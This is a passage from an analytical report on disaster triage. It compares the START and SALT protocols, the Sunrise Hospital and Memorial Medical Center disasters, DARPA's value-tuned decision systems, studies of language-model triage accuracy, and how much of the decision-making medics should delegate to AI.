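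Freeing a crushed limb can endanger a casualty who seemed stable. Suppose a concrete beam has pinned casualty E's leg for four hours. E breathes normally, has a wrist pulse and obeys commands, so START assigns a yellow tag. When rescuers lift the beam, potassium and acid from the damaged muscle can reach the heart and stop it within minutes. E may need fluids and a heart monitor before rescuers lift the beam, but none of START's questions would identify that need.

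Checking first whether a casualty can walk works poorly for bullet and knife wounds. Someone with a small hole in the chest may walk to the green area while bleeding internally. Even a casualty who can't walk will get a yellow tag, the same as someone with an uncomplicated broken leg, until breathing, pulse or consciousness fails. New York's fire department partly addressed this by adding an orange category for people who have chest pain, shortness of breath or a head injury but whose signs don't yet justify a red tag. Mehralian and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison on only 28 hypothetical patients, in which accuracy was slightly higher with the orange category (91.2%) than without it (87.1%).

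Children needed a separate version because START would tag a healthy baby red, since babies can't walk or follow commands and may take 40 breaths a minute. JumpSTART allows up to 45. It also adds rescue breaths, because a child's breathing often fails while the heart is still beating. A second version need not add much training time. *Utilization of an Asynchronous Online Learning Module Followed by Simulated Scenario* describes a course for emergency-medicine residents that covers both versions in about an hour of online study and an hour of practice.

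Protocol writers can fix faults like these once they know about them, by adding an exception, a category or a new version. The fix comes too late for the people whose injuries revealed the fault, and the next responder still has to notice which version applies.

### Sunrise Hospital after the Las Vegas shooting

On 1 October 2017 a gunman fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas. The emergency department at nearby Sunrise Hospital had 52 beds, according to HCA Healthcare's *Vegas Strong* (2017). It officially received 215 people with gunshot wounds, and the doctor in charge, Kevin Menes, thinks the true number was well over 250 because some of the lightly injured left without registering.

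*How One Las Vegas ED Saved Hundreds of Lives*, by Menes and Tintinalli, gives Menes's account of the night. About 150 patients arrived in the first 30 to 40 minutes, or one every 12 to 16 seconds. The department had four emergency physicians, a trauma surgeon and a trainee surgeon. At 30 seconds per patient, one person using START would have needed 75 minutes to sort all 150.

Menes instead sorted people by sight as staff pulled them out of police cars and pickup trucks. He guessed each bullet's path and estimated whether the patient would die now, in a few minutes or in an hour. He departed from usual practice in several ways:

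- He added an orange group for people with wounds in dangerous places who had not yet collapsed. Some had been shot in the neck or chest and were still talking to him.
- He tagged nobody dead on his own. At least ten people whom he believed dead went to the red area so that a second doctor could check.
- He sent patients to different parts of the department instead of writing tags.
- When the doctors inside fell behind, he left the sorting to a nurse, Deb Bowerman, who had been watching him do it. Textbooks give that job to the most experienced doctor.

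Menes describes the orange group as "not in the textbook", although New York already had something similar. Some of his forecasts were wrong. He sent people with neck and torso wounds to the yellow area if they looked stable enough to last beyond the first hour, but some began collapsing within that hour, including two who had neck wounds with spreading internal bleeding. Doctors could respond quickly because he had asked nurses to watch for such changes and to put in drip lines early, while veins were still easy to find.

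Surgeons performed 28 emergency operations to control damage in the first six hours and 67 operations of all kinds in the first day. That is impressive, but nobody has compared these patients with similar ones sorted by START, so we can't tell how many lives the departures saved. The check by a second doctor also had a drawback, since it sent at least ten apparently dead people to the busiest part of the department, and Menes doesn't mention any who survived.

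This is also one participant's account. In ACEP Now's *Emergency Physician and Victim Share Experiences from Las Vegas Mass Shooting*, the department's medical director, who arrived 45 minutes after the shooting began, similarly credits Menes with having staff, beds and wheelchairs waiting outside for the first patients.

Sunrise only partly improvised its response. Menes had worked with a police SWAT team and had spent years imagining an attack on a Las Vegas crowd and rehearsing what he would do, but he rarely told anyone because he thought they would find it crazy. The hospital benefited from a plan that existed mostly in one doctor's head, and it might have done much worse if he had been off duty.

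### Memorial Medical Center after Hurricane Katrina

When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005, Memorial Medical Center had plans for hurricanes, floods, power cuts and evacuations, but not for all of them at once, according to NPR's *During Katrina, Memorial Doctors Chose Who Lived, Who Died* (2013). Fink (2009) found that the 246-page emergency plan contained no guidance on a complete power failure or on evacuating through flooded streets. The hospital's facilities staff had warned the year before the storm that fairly shallow water could disable most of the building.

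As the water rose on Tuesday, many of the hospital's roughly two dozen doctors met with several nurse managers to decide who should leave first. They chose newborns in intensive care, pregnant women and critically ill adults. The head of the medical department then suggested that patients with do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders should go last, and other doctors agreed. Nothing in the disaster plan called for this. The doctors didn't consider the decision momentous at the time because they expected everyone to be out within hours.

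A DNR order means only that staff should not try to revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped. The doctor who made the suggestion believed that these patients had terminal or irreversible conditions and so had the "least to lose". Another doctor thought they would not want to be saved at other people's expense, but neither belief was written in the orders. One patient, 82-year-old Vera LeBlanc, was recovering from cancer surgery and had had a DNR order during hospital stays for more than a decade. Her son and his wife put her on a rescue boat after several doctors told them she couldn't leave.

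The backup generators failed early on Wednesday. Staff then sorted the more than 100 remaining patients into three groups. Those who could sit up or walk were 1s and would leave first. Sicker patients were 2s. Patients whom doctors judged very ill or who had DNR orders were 3s and would leave last. The staff had little or no training in triage systems and followed no protocol.

Moving the fittest patients first makes some sense when the lifts have stopped and a team has to carry each bedridden patient down several flights of stairs. Using DNR orders to choose who waited is much harder to defend, because it combined a mistake about what the orders meant with a judgment about whose life mattered less. The category also came to affect treatment. Staff still washed, fanned and comforted patients awaiting evacuation, but mostly stopped giving them oxygen or intravenous fluids.

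Relatives had little chance to correct the mistake. When Angela McManus learned of the policy, she tried to cancel her mother's DNR order, but she says staff told her no doctor was available to do it. The doctors Fink interviewed did not recall discussing the 52 patients of LifeCare, a separate company that treated long-term patients on the seventh floor.

On Thursday, as many helicopters finally arrived, staff injected at least 17 patients with morphine, a sedative or both. Fink reports that several were almost certainly not near death, citing professionals who had treated them and a doctor's review of their records. State agents arrested a surgeon over four of the deaths, but a grand jury declined to indict her. She has said she meant to relieve pain and anxiety. The DNR policy didn't call for any injections, and Fink's account doesn't establish how many patients died because they had to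 wait.

Fink was not at the hospital during the disaster. She conducted more than 500 interviews and gave particular weight to material from the time, since memories change. Her account therefore has a firmer basis than one doctor's recollection, though some of the people involved dispute parts of what others told her.

### Why discretion worked better at Sunrise

Clinicians at both hospitals went beyond their written plans, so discretion alone can't explain why one response won praise and the other led to arrests. Two differences in how they used it seem important. Patients who got worse moved up in priority at Sunrise but had a weaker claim to leave at Memorial. Sunrise also treated nobody as beyond help until two doctors agreed. At Memorial, Emmett Everett, who was paralysed and weighed 380 pounds, was still a 3 on Thursday morning, when he was alert and had fed himself breakfast. A small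 group concluded that he was too heavy to move, and he was among the patients who received injections. Several people running the evacuation told Fink they would have found a way to move him but hadn't known he was there.

The comparison has limits. Surgeons kept arriving at Sunrise all night, and the hospital had dealt with almost everyone in seven hours. Memorial's staff worked for days in extreme heat, with little sleep and no idea when help would come, and Menes might have made poor decisions there too.

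START or SALT would have helped Memorial in one respect, since neither uses DNR orders to sort patients. But they wouldn't have determined how many exhausted people to assign to carrying one patient downstairs.

A learned system might have done no better. None of the program's four current attributes (merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and search or stay) concerns DNR orders. Suppose Moreno's system had to choose between two patients, only one of whom had a DNR order. With Moreno's merit target of 0.3, the language model might rate "DNR patient last" at 0.42 for merit focus and "DNR patient first" at 0.45, and that meaningless difference would determine who waited. If developers had added a suitable attribute and tuned the system to one of the doctors at Tuesday's meeting, it would have repeated that doctor's mistake for every patient with a DNR order and still received a high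 alignment score.

### Whether text probes predict behaviour in open scenes

Developers can't ask a medic about every possible emergency, so they have to use the medic's answers to a few written questions to predict what the medic would do in situations nobody described. DARPA also made virtual reality part of the program because people make these decisions under pressure, and an immersive scene can reproduce some of that pressure.

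In McVay and colleagues' virtual-reality exercise, the attribute scores that predicted how participants treated and evacuated casualties were also related to "proximity", which presumably means how close participants stayed to casualties or danger. The exercise is the best evidence that the attributes reflect more than how people tend to answer questionnaires.

Its strength is hard to judge because McVay and colleagues don't report effect sizes or the number of participants. Virtual reality also adds noise. *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* reports that unfamiliar controllers may have slowed participants down, and that the simulator occasionally failed to alert them when they had applied a treatment wrongly. Such noise usually hides real relationships, so it is a reason to expect weak effects rather than to dismiss the ones McVay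 and colleagues found.

The virtual scenes weren't necessarily novel either, since participants were still sorting casualties in scenes that researchers had designed around the same attributes. In *Exploring ambulance clinicians’ clinical reasoning when training mass casualty incidents*, 11 senior ambulance clinicians worked through simulated incidents in virtual reality and then explained their thinking. They mostly acted without much analysis where a guideline applied, and reasoned more deliberately where guidelines were unclear or missing. If medics think differently without clear guidelines, their answers to familiar questions may not predict well what they would do in those cases. Researchers could test this by adding a hazard or dilemma unlike any of the probes.

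### Whether a tuned system keeps its target in new situations

Even if a medic's attributes carry over to a new situation, the system tuned to them may no longer match the medic. The virtual reality tests with people don't measure this, and there seems to be no published study that tunes a system to a person and then checks the match in a kind of emergency outside the tested scenarios.

The indirect evidence is mixed. McVay and colleagues found that tuning worked with several language models, so the method doesn't depend on one model, but this result doesn't involve new kinds of situation. Cohn and colleagues set the probes for an early internal test in deserts, jungles, cities and submarines, but the results they report concern how to calculate the alignment score, not whether systems kept their targets from one setting to the next. After the later dry run, in which alignment failed to predict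 trust, they concluded that the systems needed more exposure to the full range of possible behaviour in training. That suggests the team didn't expect tuning to carry over reliably from a narrow set of examples.

Studies of language models outside the program also give reason for caution. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that single-prompt tests miss how conflicts develop as an agent acts, so they built 150 multi-turn scenarios. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) includes a task in which people watch a simulated patient change over time, rate the danger, and decide when to settle on a level of urgency. Recording the rating and the decision separately helps to distinguish someone who sees less danger from someone who tolerates more of it. The study found consistent attitudes to risk in some models, so developers would have to check the model they planned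 to use.

Smith and colleagues use Sunrise as their example of a decision for which people have little experience and no good guidance. They argue that decision-support systems for such cases must reflect how experts deal with uncertainty rather than rely on rules and right answers. Their experiment didn't test this, because it used closely matched pairs of scenarios. If the first scenario in a pair involved a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, the second did too, with a different injury.

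The program's second phase may be a harder test. A medic's merit focus doesn't tell developers how that medic would balance confidentiality, integrity and availability, which Kitware describes in cybersecurity, so they would probably have to measure people again. Repeating the measurements would be sensible when entering a new field, but it isn't possible in the first hour of an unfamiliar disaster.

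### An unfamiliar chemical and a shared ambulance

A hypothetical case can test the claim that learned systems handle new situations better than protocols do. Suppose a tanker crash at a military base releases an industrial chemical that no medic there has dealt with before.

- **F** can walk and talk, and looks flushed but well.
- **G** can't walk, is vomiting and takes 34 breaths a minute.
- **E**, who has a broken thigh, is already in the only ambulance, which has one place left.

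Nobody at the scene knows that people who become flushed will stop breathing within the hour, while those who vomit will recover without treatment. F's clothes and breath also give off a vapour that could injure anyone in a closed vehicle. All three are soldiers from Moreno's unit, and none is to blame for the crash.

START tags F green and G red, which is the wrong way round. SALT probably does the same, although reassessment might catch F's decline. A language model with the same facts would probably also choose G, who looks worse by every ordinary standard. Knowing Moreno's values doesn't help, because Moreno has never heard of the chemical either.

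Then a poisons specialist calls and explains what the flushing means. Someone can add that sentence to the language model's prompt, and the model may at once reconsider every casualty on its list. START has no place for the sentence, so a commander would have to radio each medic to override the protocol. With 200 casualties and 20 medics, the learned system could have a real advantage. The advantage comes from the language model, though, and an untuned model would have it too. (In the version of the program's language-model system that Cohn and colleagues describe, medical guidance also came from outside the tuning: the software looked up official triage guidance for each case.)

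F now has the stronger medical claim, but neither START nor SALT has a rule on whether the medic may expose E to the vapour to save F. Moreno's targets for merit and affiliation don't distinguish between the options, because everyone involved is blameless and from the same unit. The attribute that comes closest to applying is personal safety, since the medic will be breathing the same air.

Suppose Moreno is brave and has a personal-safety target of 0.1. The model rates "take F" at 0.1 and "leave F" at 0.8. These ratings are 0 and 0.7 away from the target, so the system chooses to take F. It has used Moreno's willingness to risk their own life to decide how much risk E must bear. Many brave people would refuse to make that choice for a patient.

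A medic whose protocol has no answer at least has a reason to stop and think. The medic might ask E, who is awake, or strip off F's contaminated clothes, or look for an open truck. Much of what Menes credits for the flow of patients at Sunrise was this kind of improvisation, such as keeping the scanner technician at the controls while nurses lined up patients outside. A system that picks from a fixed list can take such actions only if someone has listed them. A language model could also suggest new options, but the published alignment tests score choices among options that researchers supplied.

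In this case, a learned system does better than a protocol on the medical question once someone supplies the missing fact, though its tuning doesn't contribute to that. The system also answers the moral question, which the protocol does not, but its answer comes from a value that Moreno holds about something else. The medic could still do worse than the system, as Memorial shows. To find out how often each does worse, researchers could fix a system's targets in advance, give it and the medic a set of cases like this one, and compare its choices with those the medic makes after time to reflect.

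## Using a protocol and a learned system together

A medical service doesn't have to choose between START and a system tuned to someone like Moreno. It could combine them in at least three ways:

- Ordering: the protocol assigns every category, and the learned system decides only who goes first within each one.
- Veto: the learned system proposes a category for each casualty, and the protocol can reject the proposal.
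- Protocol focus: the learned system makes every decision, and following the protocol is one of the values that developers tune it to.

### The combinations at the military base

Suppose the service uses START with a system tuned to Lee, who weighs blame heavily. On its own, the system would tag A, the suspected attacker, yellow. It would tag B grey because of the head wound and C red because of the bleeding arm. It would give the same tags as START to D, who breathes only after the medic opens the airway (red), and E, who has a broken thigh (yellow).

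| Casualty | START alone | System alone | Ordering | Veto on lower tags | Protocol focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Yellow | Red, second | Red | Red or yellow |
| B | Red | Grey | Red, third | Red | Red or grey |
| C | Green | Red | Green | Red | Green or red |
| D | Red | Red | Red, first | Red | Red |
| E | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

If the learned system only orders patients within each category, it can't put A behind E because of Lee's view of blame, but it also can't correct START's mistake about C. It still has more power than it seems to, since START's red category contains both D, who will probably live if treated, and B, who probably won't. If there are two ambulance places, ranking B third has the same effect as a grey tag. Under SALT, B is already grey, so the system would only have to order A and D.

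The veto has to work in one direction, so START rejects only proposals that lower a casualty's priority. If it could reject every proposal that differed from its own tag, its tag would always stand and the learned system would be pointless. Under the one-way rule in the table, A stays red despite Lee's view of blame, and C gets a red tag. B also stays red, even if the system's forecast is right. The service could allow a grey tag when a medic confirms it, much as Menes had a second doctor check the patients he believed dead.

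A one-way veto does not prevent over-triage. A system that proposed red for everyone would pass every check, so the service would also have to limit how many tags the system may raise. Rauch and colleagues' proposed check against military casualty-care guidelines is a looser kind of veto, because similar past decisions can justify a departure from the guidelines. SALT would be awkward to use as a veto, because a program can't check B's tag without a survival forecast, and that forecast is what is in dispute.

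START classes both A and D as red, so neither ordering nor a veto settles which of them gets the last ambulance place. If the service has ruled out blame and loyalty, it must either keep them out of the system's targets or make this choice by coin toss instead of using the system.

### Why protocol focus is the weakest guarantee

Hu and colleagues define protocol focus as a tendency to follow a rule instead of treating the circumstances as reasons for an exception. Someone with a high score sticks to the rules even when doing so seems to waste time or make people unhappy. Developers can set a system's target score for this trait high or low, as they can for any other. A system tuned to a medic who often makes exceptions would make exceptions too.

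Even the highest possible target doesn't guarantee obedience. Suppose A and E both need the last ambulance place. START puts A first, because A is red and E is yellow. Lee's targets are 1.0 for protocol focus, 0.9 for merit focus and 0.9 for affiliation focus, and E belongs to Lee's unit. The language model rates the options as follows:

| Option | Protocol focus (target 1.0) | Merit focus (target 0.9) | Affiliation focus (target 0.9) |
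|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Kitware's formula picks the option closest to the targets. If only protocol focus and merit focus count, "A first" is 0.70 away and "E first" is 0.90 away, so A gets the place. If affiliation focus also counts, the distances become 0.99 and 0.91, so E gets the place instead. Blame and loyalty together outweigh the rule, even though Lee's target for following rules is set to the maximum.

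Developers could give protocol focus more weight. In this case, counting its squared difference 1.2 times would be just enough to put A first again, but another case might need a larger weight. If they made the weight so large that nothing could outweigh it, the preference would become a rule again, but it would rely on a language model to recognize which option follows the protocol, which ordinary code could do more reliably.

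There is also little evidence that models can follow the protocol focus attribute. It was among the easier attributes to align in Hu and colleagues' tests, but with only three scenarios, a system that followed the protocol 80% of the time would get a perfect score about half the time.

### When a language model runs START

A service that adopts START still has to choose who or what will apply it. In September 2023, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues had GPT-4 apply it, as they report in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024). Five disaster physicians wrote a total of nine prompts. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 391 simulated patients, producing 35,190 triage decisions.

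GPT-4 gave the correct tag 63.9% of the time, over-triaged 32.9% and under-triaged 3.1%. People using START average about 73%. The variation was more worrying:

- For only 49.3% of the combinations of patient and prompt did GPT-4 choose the same colour all ten times.
- For 99 of the 3,519 combinations, the ten answers included both red and black.
- Only 27 of the 391 patients got a single colour across all nine prompts.
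- Accuracy ranged from 46.7% with the worst prompt to 72.0% with the best.

Consistency was no proof of accuracy either. The prompt with the least variation between runs had the second-lowest accuracy, at 54.4%.

Some of the errors may have come from the reference tags or the prompt rather than from GPT-4. The two specialists who set the correct tags disagreed about 46 patients, and a third had to decide. The researchers also told GPT-4 to answer with only a colour, which left it no room to work through START's steps. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so its 63.9% is mainly of historical interest.

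A later study, *Syn-STARTS*, included Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) had another language model write 2,000 simulated cases, each with a description, vital signs and a START tag. They then tested six models on samples of these cases and on 54 cases that people had compiled from training materials.

| Model | Cases written by a model | Cases from training materials |
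|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 92% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 72% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 86% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 29% |

Claude Opus 4 did much better on the generated cases, probably because they were tidier. The researchers had kept only cases whose description matched the vital signs, and the descriptions used about 187 different words, compared with 310 in the training materials. A medic's hurried notes would probably be less tidy than either. On the training cases, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4 differed by only about three patients.

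These scores also don't quite measure whether a model can follow START. The test prompt defined the categories in general terms and left out START's steps. Its lowest category, for instance, covered people unlikely to survive given their injuries or the care available. A model could reasonably put B there, but the researchers would mark it wrong because START tags B red. Veenhuis and colleagues found that models matched a protocol better when the prompt included it.

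Ordinary code avoids the problem. A programmer can write START in about ten lines, and if someone enters "cannot walk" and "34 breaths a minute" for A, the program will return red every time. Hagiwara and colleagues used such code to check the tag on every generated case. A programmer also needs to decide only once how to tag a patient taking exactly 30 breaths a minute, while a language model might choose differently each time.

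Code still depends on the data people enter, and it can't interpret a spoken description. A sensible system would use a language model to turn a medic's spoken report into a few fields, such as whether the casualty can walk and how fast they are breathing, and ordinary code to apply START to them. The medic could check five fields much faster than a paragraph of reasoning. A misheard number would still produce the wrong tag, but the error would be visible in the fields.

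### What learned triage can do now

Most tests from 2026 involve everyday patients rather than disasters. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven models' urgency ratings with those that 25 physicians gave 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians' ratings 61.7% of the time. A newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, exactly matched the reference in 77.3% of its answers to breathing-related questions in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. It under-triaged 4.7% of cases overall and 8% of high-risk cases. The two tests are too different to show how much the models have improved.

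Irrelevant remarks can also affect a model's judgment. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, when family or friends played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, usually towards less urgent care. A program running START would ignore such comments because it has no field for them.

The evidence is stronger for models trained specifically to predict who will deteriorate. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage, and pooled four on predicting critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. The pooled area under the curve was 0.874, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the four studies with a direct comparison, AI beat the existing method by 0.065 to 0.120.

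That doesn't show that the models make better decisions. Someone still has to choose the level of risk that warrants a red tag, and Ashour and El-Banna note that the area under the curve doesn't establish which method is better at that threshold. In their modelling, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, AI triage raises three or four more false alarms for each extra patient it finds. Moreno would accept four and so would want the model, but Lee, who would accept only one, would not. These figures are for everyday emergency departments, where false alarms do less harm than in a mass-casualty incident.

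A University at Buffalo study examined the effect of showing staff a model's advice. *Trauma triage is challenging* (Goldbaum, 2026), the university's own account, describes a test on 133 emergency calls about injured children. More than 98% of the words in the transcripts were non-medical. The language model shortened the transcripts by about 80% and recommended how large a trauma team to call, with accuracy similar to that of the hospital's trauma staff.

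When staff had made a wrong decision, seeing the model's output tripled their odds of correcting it. For example, staff who would have corrected 20% of their mistakes without the output would correct about 43% with it. The model was no more accurate than the staff, so this large benefit suggests that they made different mistakes. But Goldbaum gives no figure for how often staff abandoned a correct decision after seeing the output, so the net benefit is unclear. The researchers want a physician to accept, change or override each recommendation.

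Better measurements would help both protocols and learned systems. DARPA's Triage Challenge, a separate program from In the Moment, pays teams to develop tools for taking them. According to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, one competition uses sensors on drones and ground robots to find and assess casualties, and another uses algorithms to predict who will need a lifesaving treatment. DARPA (2026) hopes to make the more detailed second round of triage less subjective and better at predicting outcomes.

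RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge and its $1.5 million grand prize in late 2026. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scene as an open-air market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, while others wandered around asking for help. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

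Performance varied a lot between scenes in 2025. DARPA gave points for correctly identified injuries and deducted them for wrong answers. The winner, DART, scored 536 in one run and 192 in the other. For the next year's final, DARPA separately tested finding casualties, first assessment, detailed examination and vital signs, and added an exercise in which machines worked with medics.

A robot that reliably counted A's breaths would remove one source of error from START, and a scan of A's chest might show that A and D don't have equal medical claims after all.

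### How much alignment a limited task needs

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* proves mathematically that delegating everything places very different demands on a system than delegating one kind of decision. In its model, a person must decide whether to delegate to an agent without knowing the agent's beliefs and values for certain. Delegating everything makes sense only if, for every possible choice, the person expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide.

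Delegating everything to the system requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose Moreno learned exactly what the system believes and values, and still preferred option X to option Y while the system didn't. Somebody could then offer that choice, and the system might pick Y. If the range of possible choices is wide enough, a single such disagreement makes delegating everything a mistake. Moreno must therefore expect to agree with the system's preferences about every pair of options, once Moreno knows the beliefs and values behind them.

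Some disagreement is acceptable for a limited class of decisions. The paper's example is a bet that pays 1 if it rains. Suppose Moreno thinks rain is 50% likely and can let a forecaster decide whether to buy the bet. The forecaster will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. Moreno is sure that the forecaster is too timid, and that it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after one of 40%.

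| Price of the bet | Moreno's average gain alone | Average gain if the forecaster decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Moreno never does worse by delegating to the forecaster and sometimes does better, but the two still disagree. At a price of 0.90, Moreno would want to buy after hearing a forecast of 60%, because rain is then certain, but the forecaster would refuse. They share values here and disagree only about the odds. Greater accuracy can also make up for different values, as it did when Moreno had 50 decisions to delegate.

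Near-ties in triage seem like good decisions to delegate to a learned system. Suppose ordinary code finds pairs of red casualties whose estimated benefit from the ambulance differs by no more than two percentage points, and passes only those pairs to the system. If the estimates are right, a system that always chose the wrong casualty would lose at most one life per 50 choices on average. A system that ranks everyone START tags red could put B ahead of D, which might lose far more.

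But a system that always put attackers second in a tie would still break the rule against using blame, even though it would lose few lives or none. When two claims are exactly equal, a coin toss does as well as any system on survival and cannot favour D's unit. The learned system's advantage is in near-ties, where a better forecast might show that one casualty needs the ambulance more.

The limit also has to come from outside the learned system. If the system decides which casualties are tied, it can claim authority over any decision by calling it a tie. The theorem also assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and preferences, which language models often lack. The paper treats this as a reason for more caution, since delegating everything is hard to justify even when the agent is ideally rational.

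### What the medic has to control

A service that keeps a medic in charge has to decide how much the medic should do. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organization TNO, compared several possibilities in a simulated pandemic. Their 21 participants, none of them medically trained, played a doctor with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited places for treatment at home. Each handled four sets of 16 patients:

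- alone
- with advice from a software agent
- with some patients assigned to the agent
- with the agent deciding everything after receiving instructions

The researchers gave participants written guidelines, and a medical expert judged which decisions complied with them. Each participant also answered questions about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority. When the agent made decisions itself, it used both the guidelines and that participant's answers, so it was a simple aligned system.

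Compliance was highest when people and the agent divided the patients, and second highest when the agent gave advice. When the agent decided everything, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone. More patients also survived when the agent gave advice or shared the work than when people worked alone or the agent decided everything.

Some participants, unlike the agent, broke the guidelines for one patient, which let them comply more often over the whole group. They sent a very ill but otherwise fit patient to a ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone worse who might arrive later. An agent following START might also need a medic to make such exceptions, but a rigid veto would block them.

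People's ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the four rounds, even though the agent made every decision in one of them. A service therefore can't establish that medics are in control by asking them. People also reported less moral burden in the round where the agent made every decision, which is easier on medics but not clearly good for patients.

Participants' stated values also didn't predict their decisions. On a scale from −1 (always against their values) to 1 (always in line with them), average scores ranged from −0.22 to 0.12. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questions were too abstract to capture what people cared about. If so, the agent was following values that its user didn't really act on, which could happen to Moreno too.

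The experiment was small, and everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement. A better agent might also have done well by itself. Still, the results suggest that it is better to give the medic particular decisions to make than to have the medic only set the targets. At the military base, code could tag E and sort the other clear cases, while the medic decides whether B should be grey and a coin toss decides between A and D. This is manageable with five casualties, but with 200 the medic might have time to review only the grey tags.
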